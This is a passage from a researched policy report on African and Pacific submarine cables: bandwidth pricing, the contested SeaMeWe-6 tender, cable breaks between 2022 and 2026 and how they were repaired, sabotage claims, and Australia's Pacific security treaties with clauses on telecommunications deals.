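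The broker also reports that 2Africa members are unwilling to sell capacity on terms of ten years or more, and infers that they expect a shortage. Brokers profit when customers hurry to buy, so the forecast deserves some doubt, but the reluctance is plausible because the members need capacity for their own networks. SAT-3's owners had a similar incentive to hold capacity back from competitors. Nigerian buyers are better off than SAT-3's customers were because they can buy capacity on other cables.

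Google and Meta also supply AI services. Owning the Equiano cable adds little to what Google can learn from a Togolese ministry, because encryption hides the text from a cable's owner. Ownership may affect cost, however, because Google can carry its traffic to the coast on its own fibre, while a local operator has to buy capacity to reach many other services. The cost difference is trivial for text but could matter for video.

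### Did prices and speeds improve?

Wholesale prices fell sharply. A 100 Gbit/s wavelength between Europe and South Africa became 38 per cent cheaper after Equiano went live, according to TeleGeography's *International internet bandwidth connected to Africa has almost quadrupled since 2020*. Prices were already falling worldwide, so some of that drop would have happened anyway. On the Johannesburg to London route they fell 22 per cent a year between 2020 and 2023 (TeleGeography's *Bandwidth price erosion accelerating on some routes*), against a global average of 11 per cent a year from 2021 to 2024 in other TeleGeography figures. Over three years these rates compound to:

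Johannesburg to London: 1 − 0.78³ = 53 per cent

World: 1 − 0.89³ = 30 per cent

The periods differ by a year, and the earlier one includes time before Equiano opened, so the gap is only a rough guide to the cable's effect.

By February 2026 a 100 Gbit/s lease on Equiano or 2Africa cost US$18,000 to US$22,000 a month on routes such as Lisbon to Lagos, or about 20 US cents per Mbit/s, according to *African Subsea Cable Pricing* (2026), from the same broker. In 2006–2007 Ghana's most favoured buyers paid US$2,000 per Mbit/s on SAT-3. Those buyers were taking 2 Mbit/s at a time, and small customers still pay far more than the bulk price. At the bulk price, the international part of a live video stream costs about US$2 a month.

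In *The Impact of Submarine Cables on Internet Access Price*, Cariolle, Houngbonon and colleagues (2025) studied how cables affected household internet prices in about 150 countries from 2008 to 2020. Companies tend to lay cables where they expect demand, so it is hard to tell whether capacity lowers prices or market conditions attract the cable. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes capacity but should affect prices only through capacity. They also compared countries that received cables at different times.

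Doubling a country's international bandwidth cut fixed broadband prices by 32 per cent at once and mobile prices by up to 50 per cent. Fixed prices were back at their starting level four years later, while mobile prices settled about 15 per cent lower. The researchers attribute the rebound partly to concentrated markets, where a dominant company has little reason to keep prices low. Better service may also have raised prices. Customers kept more of the savings where an independent regulator could make companies share infrastructure. Three of the study's four authors worked at the IFC, which lends to cable companies, but a cable lender would have little reason to publicise the rebound. The data ends before the Equiano and 2Africa cables opened.

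In Togo, it is hard to attribute changes in internet speeds and prices to one cable. Google commissioned Africa Practice's *Equiano Regional Economic Impact Assessment* (2021), which made forecasts for other landing countries. For Togo, Africa Practice (2022) predicted that average speeds would rise from 10 to 21 Mbit/s between 2021 and 2025 and that retail prices would fall 14 per cent. In 2025, Togo's regulator measured average download speeds of 45 Mbit/s on one company's fixed fibre service and 40 Mbit/s on its main competitor's, according to Togo First's *YAS Overtakes Canalbox in Togo’s 2025 Fibre Internet Rankings* (2026). These figures exclude mobile users, so they do not test the forecast. In January 2025, the regulator also cut the maximum price of dark fibre (unused strands that other companies can rent) by 60 per cent, according to Ranjan's *Togo’s Regulatory Authority Cuts Wholesale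 Telecom Prices by 60%* (2025). That cut would have lowered costs on land even without a new undersea cable.

Upload speeds were 14.8 Mbit/s on the faster service and 9.4 Mbit/s on the slower one. Uploading an AI agent's 700 KB screenshot would take about 0.4 seconds on the faster service, 0.6 seconds on the slower one and 1.1 seconds on a 5 Mbit/s line. Only the faster service could carry live video at 10 Mbit/s.

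### How SubCom won SeaMeWe-6

SeaMeWe-6 runs from Singapore to France and lands in Djibouti and Egypt. The fullest account of its tender is a 2023 Reuters investigation, which the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reprinted. Reuters interviewed six people who were directly involved. All were anonymous, but several American agencies confirmed parts of the story on the record.

HMN Tech bid about US$500 million and SubCom about US$750 million. Consortium members China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom supported HMN Tech. Microsoft, Orange and India's Bharti Airtel worried about the American reaction but found the price difference hard to ignore. In mid-2020 the members agreed verbally to choose HMN Tech, with SubCom as the backup.

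SubCom had already secured backing from the US Export-Import Bank and asked the Commerce Department for help. American ambassadors in at least six countries wrote to local members of the consortium, and diplomats met executives in at least five. They warned that the United States might impose sanctions on HMN Tech, which would prevent American technology companies, the most likely large customers, from using the cable. One Asian executive received a printed spreadsheet showing the projected losses. "They said we'd go bankrupt. It was a persuasive argument," the executive told Reuters. Chinese diplomats were lobbying for HMN Tech at the same time.

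The US Trade and Development Agency (USTDA) also offered training grants worth US$3.8 million to five companies on the route. Telecom Egypt and a Bharti Airtel subsidiary were to get US$1 million each, and Djibouti Telecom, Sri Lanka Telecom and the Maldives' Dhivehi Raajjeyge Gulhun US$600,000 each. USTDA wrote in its newsletter that it had offered the help to five countries "if they chose SubCom". The White House said in a June 2022 fact sheet that American agencies had "collectively helped secure" the contract.

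By the end of 2020, Telecom Egypt, Orange, Bharti Airtel and the Sri Lankan and Bangladeshi members were having second thoughts, mostly for fear of sanctions. The consortium asked for final offers in February 2021. SubCom came down to about US$600 million and HMN Tech to US$475 million. Microsoft, Orange and Singapore's SingTel argued that SubCom was now the better deal once the risk of sanctions was counted. Their argument can be put as a sum. If *p* is the chance of sanctions and *L* the loss they would cause, SubCom's extra US$125 million was worth paying when

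*p* × *L* > US$125 million

If sanctions made the cable worthless, the members would lose at least the US$475 million they had paid for it, so SubCom was the better choice if the chance of sanctions was above 26 per cent. The members could not estimate that chance independently, because the government warning of sanctions would also decide whether to impose them.

If the dozen or so members had shared the extra cost equally, each would have paid around US$10 million more for SubCom's cable. Telecom Egypt's US$1 million training grant would have covered a tenth of that, so the threat of sanctions probably mattered much more than the grants.

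The members voted in late 2021, and most chose SubCom. China Telecom and China Mobile left, giving up a planned joint stake of 20 per cent. Three people told Reuters that the Chinese government would not let the two companies take part if SubCom was the builder. China Unicom stayed. Telekom Malaysia and Indonesia's Telin joined, and some existing members raised their shares. SubCom (2022) announced the contract in February. The consortium was paying for the cable, although the South China Morning Post's *US takes China rivalry over African influence underwater* called it US-funded. American public money went to the training and to supporting SubCom's bid.

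In December 2021 the United States restricted exports to HMN Tech, on the grounds that the company intended to acquire American technology for China's military. The restriction does not in itself have the effect the diplomats had described, which was to stop American companies from using a cable that HMN Tech built. PEACE, another HMN Tech cable, opened three months after the restriction.

A senior State Department official told Reuters that HMN Tech could put remote surveillance equipment inside the cable, but offered no evidence. According to Reuters' sources, China delayed another cable's permit for the South China Sea over fears that the Japanese builder, NEC, might install spying equipment. NEC said it does not do this.

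The SeaMeWe-6 cable reached Egypt in July 2025 (TechCabal, *How pricing, fibre and 5G collided in African telecoms in 2025*, 2025). USTDA has since paid for a study of extending the Medusa cable along Africa's Atlantic coast.

### Were African governments forced to choose?

SeaMeWe-6 is the strongest evidence that they were. Telecom Egypt and Djibouti Telecom both belonged to state-controlled groups. A foreign government offered them money to choose one bidder and warned consortium members against the other, HMN Tech. Telecom Egypt had gone along with HMN Tech before the warnings and changed its mind afterwards. But Telecom Egypt had only one vote among many, and this was a single contract.

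Neither country had to give up Chinese-built cables. Egypt and Djibouti both have landings on PEACE, Kenya has PEACE and 2Africa, and Senegal has SHARE and 2Africa. According to the Internet Society's *2024 West Africa Submarine Cable Outage Report* (2024), Cameroon used SAIL in 2024 alongside the consortium-owned SAT-3 and WACS. Meta shares 2Africa with China Mobile. Bashfield and Strating describe American and allied efforts to keep Chinese companies out of cables as "friendshoring", but their detailed cases are all in the Pacific, where excluding one bid could leave an island without a cable for years. A large African coastal market could turn down one supplier and still get another cable soon afterwards.

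The opposite claim, that African governments played the suppliers off against each other, requires evidence that one side's offer won better terms from the other. SeaMeWe-6 is weak evidence of this. SubCom cut its price by US$150 million, but the consortium still paid US$600 million after having already settled on a US$500 million cable. Its members, most of them not African, received US$3.8 million in training in return for the extra US$100 million.

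Cameroon won a new repayment schedule in 2019 by withholding money from its Chinese lender, and no published evidence shows a competing Western offer. Senegal and Kenya hedged by accepting cables from several sources, which reduced their reliance on any one of them. Hedging does not require bargaining, but few of the contracts are public, so private bargaining may still have taken place.

Countries with large markets or good positions on a cable route could also hedge more easily. Gambia, Guinea and Liberia each had only one undersea cable in 2024, ACE, and no second supplier.

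## 2022 to 2026: what cable breaks showed

Cables in the Pacific and around Africa broke several times between 2022 and 2026, and internet monitors recorded how much traffic many affected countries lost. The losses depended less on how many cables a country had than on whether a single event could break them all.

### Tonga, January 2022

On 15 January 2022 the Hunga Tonga–Hunga Haʻapai volcano erupted and sent dense currents of sediment along the seabed, breaking both of Tonga's cables, the one to Fiji and the domestic one to the northern islands. The blackout hampered the relief effort, and most Tongans had no internet for 38 days, until a ship repaired the Fiji cable. Repairing the domestic cable took almost 18 months, according to Kang's *The Role of Governments in Subsea Cable Repair*, published in August 2026 by Australia's Cable Connectivity and Resilience Centre. The currents had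 destroyed 110 km of it, more than the stock of spare cable could replace, and new cable takes six to nine months to make and deliver. The Fiji repair relied on 59 km of cable from New Caledonia's telecommunications operator and three repair kits donated by Southern Cross.

### West Africa, March 2024

The ACE, SAT-3, WACS and MainOne cables failed off Côte d'Ivoire on 14 March 2024. Tomé and Belson (2024), in *Undersea cable failures cause Internet disruptions for multiple African countries*, counted 13 affected countries and put the start at about 05:00 UTC. According to Africa Bandwidth Maps, MainOne's operator reported that its cable broke at 07:43, about 3 km down, too deep for anchors or fishing gear. The likely cause was a seabed landslide. All four cables land at Abidjan, near an undersea canyon (Capacity Media, *Google’s Equiano cable comes to the rescue during West African subsea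 outage*).

In Côte d'Ivoire and Liberia, 93 per cent of active blocks of internet addresses stopped responding, according to *large Internet outage in West Africa*, a post by ANT Lab at the University of Southern California. Liberia's only cable was ACE. Côte d'Ivoire had five, but four ran through the same stretch of seabed, and the fifth, owned by Maroc Telecom, evidently could not carry everyone's traffic.

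Lagos partly recovered within about seven hours. The Internet Society reported that networks in several countries switched to Google's Equiano cable, which does not land in Côte d'Ivoire, and that traffic on Equiano rose fourfold. Landlocked Niger stayed online by satellite and a land route through Burkina Faso to Benin. Internet exchange points, where local networks pass traffic directly to each other, generally kept running, so people could still reach content stored in their own country.

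SAT-3 was fully working again by 6 April, after 23 days. MainOne's operator expected its repair to take up to nine weeks, finishing between 5 and 16 May.

### East Africa and the Red Sea, 2024 and 2025

Eastern Africa had lost capacity a few weeks before the West African cables broke. Three Red Sea cables, Seacom, AAE-1 and EIG, failed on 24 February 2024. The anchor of the Rubymar, a cargo ship that a missile had damaged six days earlier, probably caused the failures. *East African Internet connectivity again impacted by submarine cable cuts*, by Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for many websites, lists Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and Mozambique among the countries reportedly affected, but the Internet Society found no reports of outages in Africa. Other routes apparently had room for the diverted traffic, but carrying it left them with less spare capacity for the next fault.

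The next fault came on 12 May off South Africa's east coast, where the EASSy and Seacom cables broke, probably because a ship dragged its anchor. Traffic at first fell by 10 to 25 per cent in Kenya, Uganda, Madagascar and Mozambique, and by a third or more in Rwanda, Malawi and Tanzania. No country went offline, because networks switched to other cables and land routes, though these quickly became congested.

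Kenya recovered better than Tanzania for at least two reasons. Its largest operator, Safaricom, already had capacity on several cables. Kenya also hosted 60 per cent of its 1,000 most popular websites domestically, compared with 25 per cent in Tanzania, according to the Internet Society's *2024 East Africa Submarine Cable Outage Report* (2024).

Repairs to EASSy and Seacom off South Africa took 22 days. The three Red Sea faults were still unrepaired after 79 days, and Kang writes that territorial disputes delayed the work.

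More Red Sea cables failed near Jeddah in September 2025, and connections slowed in India, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft warned Azure cloud customers to expect delays on traffic through the Middle East and rerouted that traffic.

### Cloud and AI services during the breaks

There is little direct evidence about AI because the monitors did not report AI traffic separately, so the nearest evidence comes from cloud services. On 14 March 2024, Microsoft's Teams and Office 365 stopped working even in African countries that the cable breaks had not directly affected. Microsoft rerouted its traffic and restored the services later that day. Customers with a working cable could therefore lose a service because the provider's route used a broken cable.

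In May 2024 the problem was that large cloud companies had built their data centres in South Africa. Two faults cut every undersea link between South Africa and East Africa. In Rwanda, cloud services suffered badly, while traffic at the local exchange point fell only slightly.

AI services are probably more exposed to cable breaks than ordinary websites, because a local server can store a copy of a popular page, but an AI provider normally has to compute each answer from scratch. An open-weight model running inside the country would keep working during a break.

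Satellite backup could carry text questions to a chatbot and its answers. Pacific operators typically buy enough backup for 10 to 15 per cent of normal traffic, which covers essential users such as banks, airlines and government. Even a tenth of the capacity that Kiribati used in 2016 would carry about 250 questions and answers a second. In a long outage, a ministry could probably keep using its chatbot, but most households would lose access.

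### The war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 damaged data centres before it damaged any cable in the Strait of Hormuz. In March, Iranian strikes hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged infrastructure near another in Bahrain. Ohlsen (2026) reports in *Natural disasters and government interference* that on 30 April Amazon still described its Emirates cloud region as unable to support customers reliably, and that traffic to it stayed low. Customers in that position need a copy of the service in another region, because a second cable would not help them.

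Cochrane reported in late May that no cable in the Strait of Hormuz had been damaged (*Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet*, 2026). In October, two Iranian security officials told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to attack Gulf cables if the fighting resumed, and one said Iran would try to prevent repairs (*Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*, The Straits Times, 2026).

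Alan Mauldin of TeleGeography told Reuters that less than 1 per cent of international bandwidth passes through the strait. He put the Red Sea's share at about 3 per cent of global international demand and about 10 per cent of traffic between regions. Cochrane gives a much higher figure, about 30 per cent of global traffic, for the route to the Gulf through Egypt and the Red Sea. TeleGeography's estimate deserves more weight because the firm tracks capacity on individual cables. The Red Sea matters far more to East Africa than the strait does, because cables there carry the region's traffic to Europe and Asia.

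The war has also delayed new cables. Alcatel Submarine Networks suspended work on 2Africa Pearls, the extension of the 2Africa cable to the Gulf, and SeaMeWe-6 is reportedly late for similar reasons.

### How much a second cable helps

Suppose a cable has a fault every two years and each repair takes 30 days. The share of time it is out of service is

0.5 faults a year × 30 days ÷ 365 days = 4.1 per cent, or 360 hours a year

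If a second cable has the same record and its faults are independent, both are down for

4.1 per cent × 4.1 per cent = 0.17 per cent, or about 15 hours a year

This is a long-run average. The country would have a total blackout about once every 24 years, lasting about 15 days.

The assumed fault rate is plausible. The world's roughly 559 cable systems need about 190 repairs a year, or one fault per system every three years. Cables in the Pacific fail less often, but repair ships there have much further to travel.

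The benefit shrinks quickly if the cables share a risk. If a fraction *s* of each cable's faults comes from events that break both, the two are down together for roughly

*s* × 4.1 per cent + ((1 − *s*) × 4.1 per cent)²

The table applies this formula and two variations.

| Arrangement | Hours a year with no cable |
|---|---|
| One cable | 360 |
| Two independent cables | 15 |
| Two independent cables, 60-day repairs | 59 |
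| Two cables, one fault in ten breaks both | 48 |
| Two cables, half of faults break both | 184 |
| Two independent cables that join one trunk, which fails every ten years | 87 |

Total blackout time roughly triples even if only one fault in ten is shared. Cables can share faults when they use the same trench, landing station or onward route.

Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, looked for shared landing areas among 68 cable systems on twelve intercontinental routes. Depending on the route, between 31 and 100 per cent of the possible cable pairs came ashore within 25 km of each other. The same test flagged ten of the eleven pairs that single events had damaged together in 2024. A test that flags so many pairs will catch most of the damaged ones, so this result is weaker evidence for the test than it appears. The test is still a cheap way for a government to find out which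 of its backup cables need closer examination.

Tonga's new cable has a weakness, because the capital, Nuku'alofa, can reach it only through the domestic cable. If the new cable had existed in January 2022 and survived the eruption, it could have kept Vava'u online, but Nuku'alofa would still have lost both routes. To protect the capital from another such eruption, Tonga would need a second international landing on the main island or a domestic route well away from the volcano. Solomon Islands and Papua New Guinea share a different weakness, the Coral Sea Cable's single trunk, and both plan further cables.

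A second cable also doesn't prevent outages caused by power cuts or government shutdowns. When a typhoon cut the electricity in Guam in April 2026, internet traffic there fell by as much as 80 per cent. That month Sudan's government shut down the internet ten times, for about three and a half hours each, to stop cheating in exams. Those shutdowns totalled about 35 hours, more than twice as long as a country with two independent cables would lose to cable breaks in an average year.

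### How a cable gets repaired

Most cable owners in the South Pacific, about 30 of them, share a maintenance agreement that gives them the same repair service. OMS Group of Malaysia runs it with Alcatel Submarine Networks. One ship, the Lodbrog, covers the whole zone from its base in Fiji, and spare parts are stored in Samoa.

Engineers on shore first locate the fault, and the ship usually has to set out within 24 hours. The ship takes about eight days to reach Port Moresby. In deep water, the crew drags a hook along the seabed, cuts the cable and lifts one end at a time. The crew then splices in new cable about three times as long as the water depth, so a break at 5,000 m needs about 15 km. The work on site takes five to seven days in good weather, and the whole repair takes two to four weeks.

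Ship rules, permits and simultaneous faults can delay repairs further. Indonesia requires an Indonesian-flagged ship, and its permit process added six to seven weeks to one recent repair, while Australia and New Zealand require no repair permit. If two cables fail at once, one has to wait. The ship often goes first to the fault reported first, though a total outage takes priority over a fault that leaves traffic flowing. The cable owners settle the order among themselves, and governments have no formal say.

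Maintenance already makes up 25 to 50 per cent of annual running costs for most owners in the zone. The operator charges by the kilometre, so a second cable adds to the bill while bringing in little new revenue. Some owners have stayed out of the agreement to save money. If their cable broke, they would have to find a ship and pay the full cost themselves.

The world has about 62 cable ships, of which only about 19 are on maintenance contracts. allAfrica's *Laying On Thin Water* (2026) warns that sub-Saharan Africa has too few repair ships for its growing number of cables. In 2024, repairs there depended heavily on one ship, the Léon Thévenin, which was in Cape Town when the East African cables broke.

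### Accident or sabotage?

According to the International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, anchors cause 15 per cent of repairs and fishing 27 per cent. Another 42 per cent come from one or the other, and landslides, earthquakes, abrasion and equipment failure account for the rest. These categories don't cover intent, so if a captain dragged an anchor on purpose, the damage would still be counted under anchors. The number of repairs has stayed steady while the total length of cable has grown, which is evidence against a large rise in sabotage, though a few attacks would not show up in the total.

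A report from the Australian National University, partly funded by Australia's Department of Defence, argues that states are "actively probing and testing cable infrastructure in peacetime". *Submarine cables in Australia, Indo-Pacific face growing attack risk* (Pearlman, 2026) describes the report's main examples: the cables to Taiwan's Matsu Islands, which broke 27 times between 2018 and 2022, and a Chinese-flagged ship accused of cutting two cables in the Baltic in November 2024.

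The Chinese state newspaper Global Times replied the same day. Li (2026), in *Australia's defense‑funded report hypes risks to subsea cables to 'serve military goals'*, quotes Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar of Australia, who says that most damage is accidental and that independent bodies should investigate before anyone assigns blame. The newspaper has an interest in defending China, but Chen is right on the first point. Taiwan has since jailed a Chinese captain for damaging cables, so some cases have gone beyond suspicion. However, Kang writes that nobody has yet legally proved that a state was behind deliberate damage to a telecommunications cable.

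Public claims of sabotage sometimes come with little evidence. Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption* reported that Syria's state operator blamed sabotage for damage to its cable to Egypt. In November 2026 the Financial Times found that at least four ships, three of them tankers under American sanctions, had followed unusual courses and lingered over cable routes in the Gulf of Oman, according to ynet's *ספינות הקשורות לאיראן עקבו אחר כבלי תקשורת במפרץ* (2026). These movements, soon after Iran's threats, are a reason to watch the ships, but they do not establish that an attack was planned.

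The breaks in Tonga and West Africa had natural causes, as far as anyone knows, and an accidental anchor drag probably caused the East African one. An attack on the Rubymar led to its anchor damaging cables, though the attackers may not have intended this. For Pacific and African states, accidents are the more common danger, but a deliberate attack could do more harm if the attacker also kept repair ships away. One repair operator told a British parliamentary inquiry that it would be unlikely to work in a conflict zone without a military escort.

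### What governments could do

Kang distinguishes slow repair in normal times from a crisis in which no repair ship comes. A war could cause such a crisis, as could a foreign government ordering its operators not to serve a particular country. No state in Oceania owns a specialised repair ship, so Kang compares several ways to guarantee access to one.

| Option | Advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
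| A national repair ship | The most control | Costs US$105–180 million to build and needs 50 to 60 trained crew |
| A government-owned ship leased to a repair company | Experienced crew, with a right to recall the ship in an emergency | Mostly idle if based in the Pacific, up to two weeks away if based in Asia |
| A ship shared by several Pacific states | Lower cost for each state | Governments must agree whose cable comes first |
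| Repair equipment that fits an existing ship | No need to buy a dedicated ship | Still needs a suitable ship, spare parts and trained crew |

The Pacific has too few faults to keep a second ship busy. Basing one there permanently would roughly double maintenance costs per kilometre, and crews that seldom repair cables do it less well. Leasing a ship based in Asia would avoid both problems, but it would make a response more certain, not faster.

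Kang does not recommend any one option. The fault record supports starting with cheaper measures, since most breaks are accidents and the usual problem is slow repair. Governments can drop repair permits and speed up visas for crews. They can also restrict anchoring and fishing near cables, although companies may then crowd new cables into the protected zone and recreate the shared risk. Donors have the most influence before construction, when they can require separate landing sites and pay for the first years of maintenance.

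Donor governments' security policies can slow cable repairs. The United States has reportedly warned the large technology companies not to use Chinese repair operators, which leaves fewer ships to repair their cables.

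## 2023 to 2026: Pacific treaties with telecommunications clauses

Between 2017 and 2021, Australia and the United States had to head off each Chinese cable bid separately, once in the middle of a tender. Australia has since written its conditions into four treaties, which it signed with Tuvalu, Nauru, Papua New Guinea and Vanuatu between November 2023 and June 2026. Each contains a critical-infrastructure clause, which gives one state a say over third parties' involvement in another's telecommunications, ports or power. The clauses also cover future projects, including cables and phone networks that Australia is not paying for.

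### What the clauses require

Under Article 4(4) of the Falepili Union, Tuvalu "shall mutually agree with Australia" any partnership with another state or entity on security and defence, including telecommunications, ports, energy and cyber security (DFAT, *Treaty text Falepili Union*). Nauru accepted the same wording in December 2024. Article 5(6) of its treaty applies the wording to banking, telecommunications, defence and policing, while Article 5(7) provides only for consultation on ports, aviation and energy (DFAT, *Nauru-Australia treaty between Australia and Nauru*).

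The duty binds only Tuvalu, although the word "mutually" makes it sound reciprocal. The Strategist's *The Falepili Union and the question of Pacific sovereignty* notes that Tuvalu gets no say over Australia's own agreements, such as the AUKUS submarine pact with the United States and Britain. If Australia withholds agreement, Tuvalu cannot go ahead without breaking the treaty, so RNZ (2024) is right to describe the clause as a veto.

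In May 2024 the two governments' foreign ministers signed DFAT's *Explanatory memorandum*, which sets out a softer reading of the clause but is not legally binding. Under the memorandum, Tuvalu can open talks with anyone without asking Australia first. Australia expects to have concerns only in "a narrow set of circumstances", and none about cooperation with other members of the Pacific Islands Forum. If Tuvalu is unsure whether the clause applies, it asks the Australian High Commissioner, so Australia judges how far its own veto extends.

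Vanuatu signed the Nakamal Agreement on 29 June 2026. In Article 8, it "agrees to consult Australia" about third parties in its critical infrastructure, including "telecommunications and digital" infrastructure (text in DFAT, *Vanuatu*). Australia must give technical advice and practical support during the consultation. Vanuatu would not accept a duty to reach agreement with Australia, so it can then proceed over an Australian objection.

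Papua New Guinea's clause is in the Pukpuk Treaty, a defence pact it signed with Australia in October 2025. Under Annex C in DFAT's *Papua New Guinea*, the two governments "shall mutually determine" other parties' involvement in Papua New Guinea's critical infrastructure if that involvement may compromise the governments' ability to carry out the treaty. The clause is nearly as strict as Tuvalu's but applies to fewer projects. The treaty does not define critical infrastructure.

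The table ranks the treaties by how much control they give Australia over telecommunications deals, strongest first.

| Treaty | A third party's telecommunications deal | Other infrastructure | Australian defence access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauru, 2024 | Needs Australia's agreement | Agreement for banking; consultation for ports, aviation and energy | Only for help that both sides have agreed |
| Tuvalu, 2023 | Needs Australia's agreement | Agreement for ports and energy | When Tuvalu has asked for help and Australia gives notice |
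| Papua New Guinea, 2025 | Needs agreement if it may compromise the treaty | The same | Unimpeded at listed sites, and wider for particular operations |
| Vanuatu, 2026 | Needs consultation | Consultation | No right in the text |

Nauru ranks above Tuvalu because its clause covers telecommunications directly, while Tuvalu's treats them as one kind of security matter. Article 5(9) of Nauru's treaty also bars third parties from using the infrastructure for security purposes, but this does not restrict Australia, which is a party to the treaty. Vanuatu promises more broadly in its treaty that its infrastructure will stay free from "any form of foreign interference or unauthorised access", but Australia does not make that promise. None of the four treaties explicitly commits Australia not to intercept its partner's traffic.

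### What happens in a disagreement

Suppose Tuvalu wanted a Chinese company to build a second landing station. It could negotiate freely and then ask the Australian High Commissioner for Australia's view. If Australia objected, either government could call a joint committee, which would have to meet within two weeks. All four treaties forbid the parties to take a dispute to a court, a tribunal or any other third party. If the committee failed to settle the matter, Tuvalu could drop the plan or proceed in breach of the treaty.

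Either party to Tuvalu's treaty can lawfully suspend its obligations by written notice while a dispute continues, or leave the treaty on 12 months' notice. Vanuatu can suspend its obligations just as quickly but must give 24 months' notice to leave. Nauru must spend six months trying to resolve a dispute before it can suspend its obligations. The Pukpuk Treaty has no suspension clause, and leaving it takes 12 months.

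Because of these exits, the veto binds a government only while that government values what Australia gives in return. The four states received quite different things.

| State | What it conceded | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | Agreement on security partners and infrastructure; access for Australian forces that come to help | Up to 280 residence visas a year at first; help against military attack, disasters and pandemics; recognition that its statehood will survive sea-level rise |
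| Nauru | Agreement on security, banking and telecommunications; consultation on other infrastructure | A$100 million in budget support, A$40 million for policing, and help to keep its banking services |
| Papua New Guinea | Joint decisions on some infrastructure; Australian use of listed sites; Australian jurisdiction over Australian personnel | A mutual defence commitment, and a route for up to 10,000 citizens into Australia's forces |
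| Vanuatu | Consultation on infrastructure; no foreign military base; police requests to Forum members first | Budget support with no amount in the text, digital infrastructure, police training, easier travel |

Tuvalu has roughly 10,000 people, so 280 visas a year would let nearly 3 per cent of the population settle in Australia annually. A Tuvaluan government would find it hard to risk that for a cheaper landing station. Nauru's A$140 million is roughly A$12,000 per person. Nauru also needs Australia to keep a bank operating there, which may matter more than the money.

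Vanuatu's gain is less clear. Australia had earlier announced funding of A$500 million over ten years, according to the Reuters report *Australia, Vanuatu sign delayed security deal that is seen as curbing China* (Pal, 2026). Asked at the signing whether Australia would still pay that much, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replied that the figures would appear in the year-end budget update (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*). Even the full amount would be only A$50 million a year, which is what Vanuatu already receives in Australian aid.

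### Nauru's deal with a Chinese company

In August 2025, eight months after Nauru signed its treaty with Australia, its foreign minister, Lionel Aingimea, signed an investment proposal in Beijing with the China Rural Revitalisation and Development Corporation. The signing tested how much notice Australia would get. Nauru valued the proposal at about A$1 billion, or more than A$80,000 for each person in the country. RNZ (2025) reported that Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, could not find any information about the company.

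Australian officials learned of the proposal from a media release, according to AAP's *Australia in the dark over China-Nauru development deal*. Pat Conroy, the minister for the Pacific, said that Australia was working with Nauru to find out whether the deal activated the treaty, and that Australia did not oppose help from other countries (AAP's *Australia to probe $1b Chinese company deal with Nauru*). Another Australian official later played down the concerns.

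Australia's security treaty with Nauru was not yet in force. Baird Maritime's *Australia pushes to ratify Nauru security treaty ahead of China investment* reports that officials planned to ratify it by the following month. Nauru therefore probably had no duty to consult when it signed the China investment deal, although a state that has signed a treaty should not act to defeat its purpose.

Even if the treaty had been in force, the proposal might not have required Australia's agreement. National Indigenous Times' *Pacific funds pledged by China, US before key meeting* lists renewable energy, phosphate, fisheries and water among the proposal's sectors. The treaty requires Australia's agreement for banking and telecommunications, but only consultation for energy infrastructure, under Article 5(7). Press accounts that describe a veto over all of Nauru's critical infrastructure overstate the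 treaty's terms.

The episode exposed a practical weakness in all four clauses. Australia depends on the other government to tell it about a deal. Nauru's treaty has no register of contracts and no penalty for late notice. Australia's embassy might hear of a proposed cable early because cables take years to plan, but a ministry can sign a software contract in an afternoon.

### Vanuatu refuses the first draft

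In August 2025, ministers from Australia and Vanuatu met on the island of Tanna to mark a provisional agreement. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese travelled to Vanuatu in September to sign it, but the signing did not go ahead. Vanuatu's prime minister, Jotham Napat, said a coalition partner feared the pact would limit the country's ability to get infrastructure money from other countries. China is Vanuatu's largest external creditor, and Chinese loans paid for the presidential offices, the parliament building and roads.

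Joanne Wallis, a security scholar at the University of Adelaide, writes in *The Nakamal Agreement* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that Australia then withdrew the promised A$500 million and left Vanuatu out of a scheme that grants residence visas to Pacific citizens. After that, Vanuatu began negotiating a parallel pact with China, the Namele Agreement. A namele is a cycad leaf, and two of them laid across the path close a *nakamal*, the traditional meeting house the Australian treaty is named after.

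Siobhan McDonnell, an Australian lawyer and anthropologist who advises Vanuatu's government, alleges wider Australian pressure in *The Nakamal Agreement has been signed, but at what cost?* (Devpolicy Blog, 2026). Senior Vanuatu officials told McDonnell that Australia had also held back money for several sectors and for a renewable energy programme, and that its High Commissioner had stopped meeting ministers. The visa exclusion is on the public record because Australia published the list of eligible countries. The other allegations come from officials with a side in the dispute.

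The treaty Vanuatu eventually signed provides for consultation where Australia had wanted approval, according to RANE's *Australia Vanuatu countries sign pact to limit foreign military access* (2026). The wording changed in Vanuatu's favour after it had refused to sign and had turned to China, which is better evidence of a small state bargaining between rivals than anything in the African cable deals. However, the talks with China may not have caused the change, because Australia had also suffered a public embarrassment in September and wanted a treaty.

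Napat told Australian reporters on 29 June that the Namele Agreement was awaiting clearance from Beijing and that Vanuatu would share the text. He had said earlier that the agreement had no security elements. In October, PINA's *Vanuatu says it expects fall in China’s police presence* (2026) reported that the government expected the Australian treaty to reduce the number of Chinese police in the country. The treaty does not stop Vanuatu from borrowing from China for a Chinese-built network once it has consulted Australia.

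### Critics and defenders

Critics disagree about whether the clauses do too much or too little. Wallis thinks the Nakamal clause is unenforceable. If Vanuatu took Chinese infrastructure money without consulting Australia, Australia could retaliate only by cutting support, which might push Vanuatu closer to China. McDonnell objects that the treaty puts all the security obligations on Vanuatu, while Australia hosts American military facilities and entered AUKUS without telling Pacific leaders. One former Tuvaluan leader called the Falepili Union "shameful", and Devpolicy Blog's *The Australia-Tuvalu Falepili Union* (2023) argued that Tuvalu was ceding wide-ranging control. A former Papua New Guinean defence force commander and China both said the Pukpuk Treaty infringed the country's independence. Devpolicy Blog's *Australia’s risk in PNG* adds that a duty to defend Australia contradicts Papua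 New Guinea's policy of being "friends to all, enemies to none" and could harm its trade with China.

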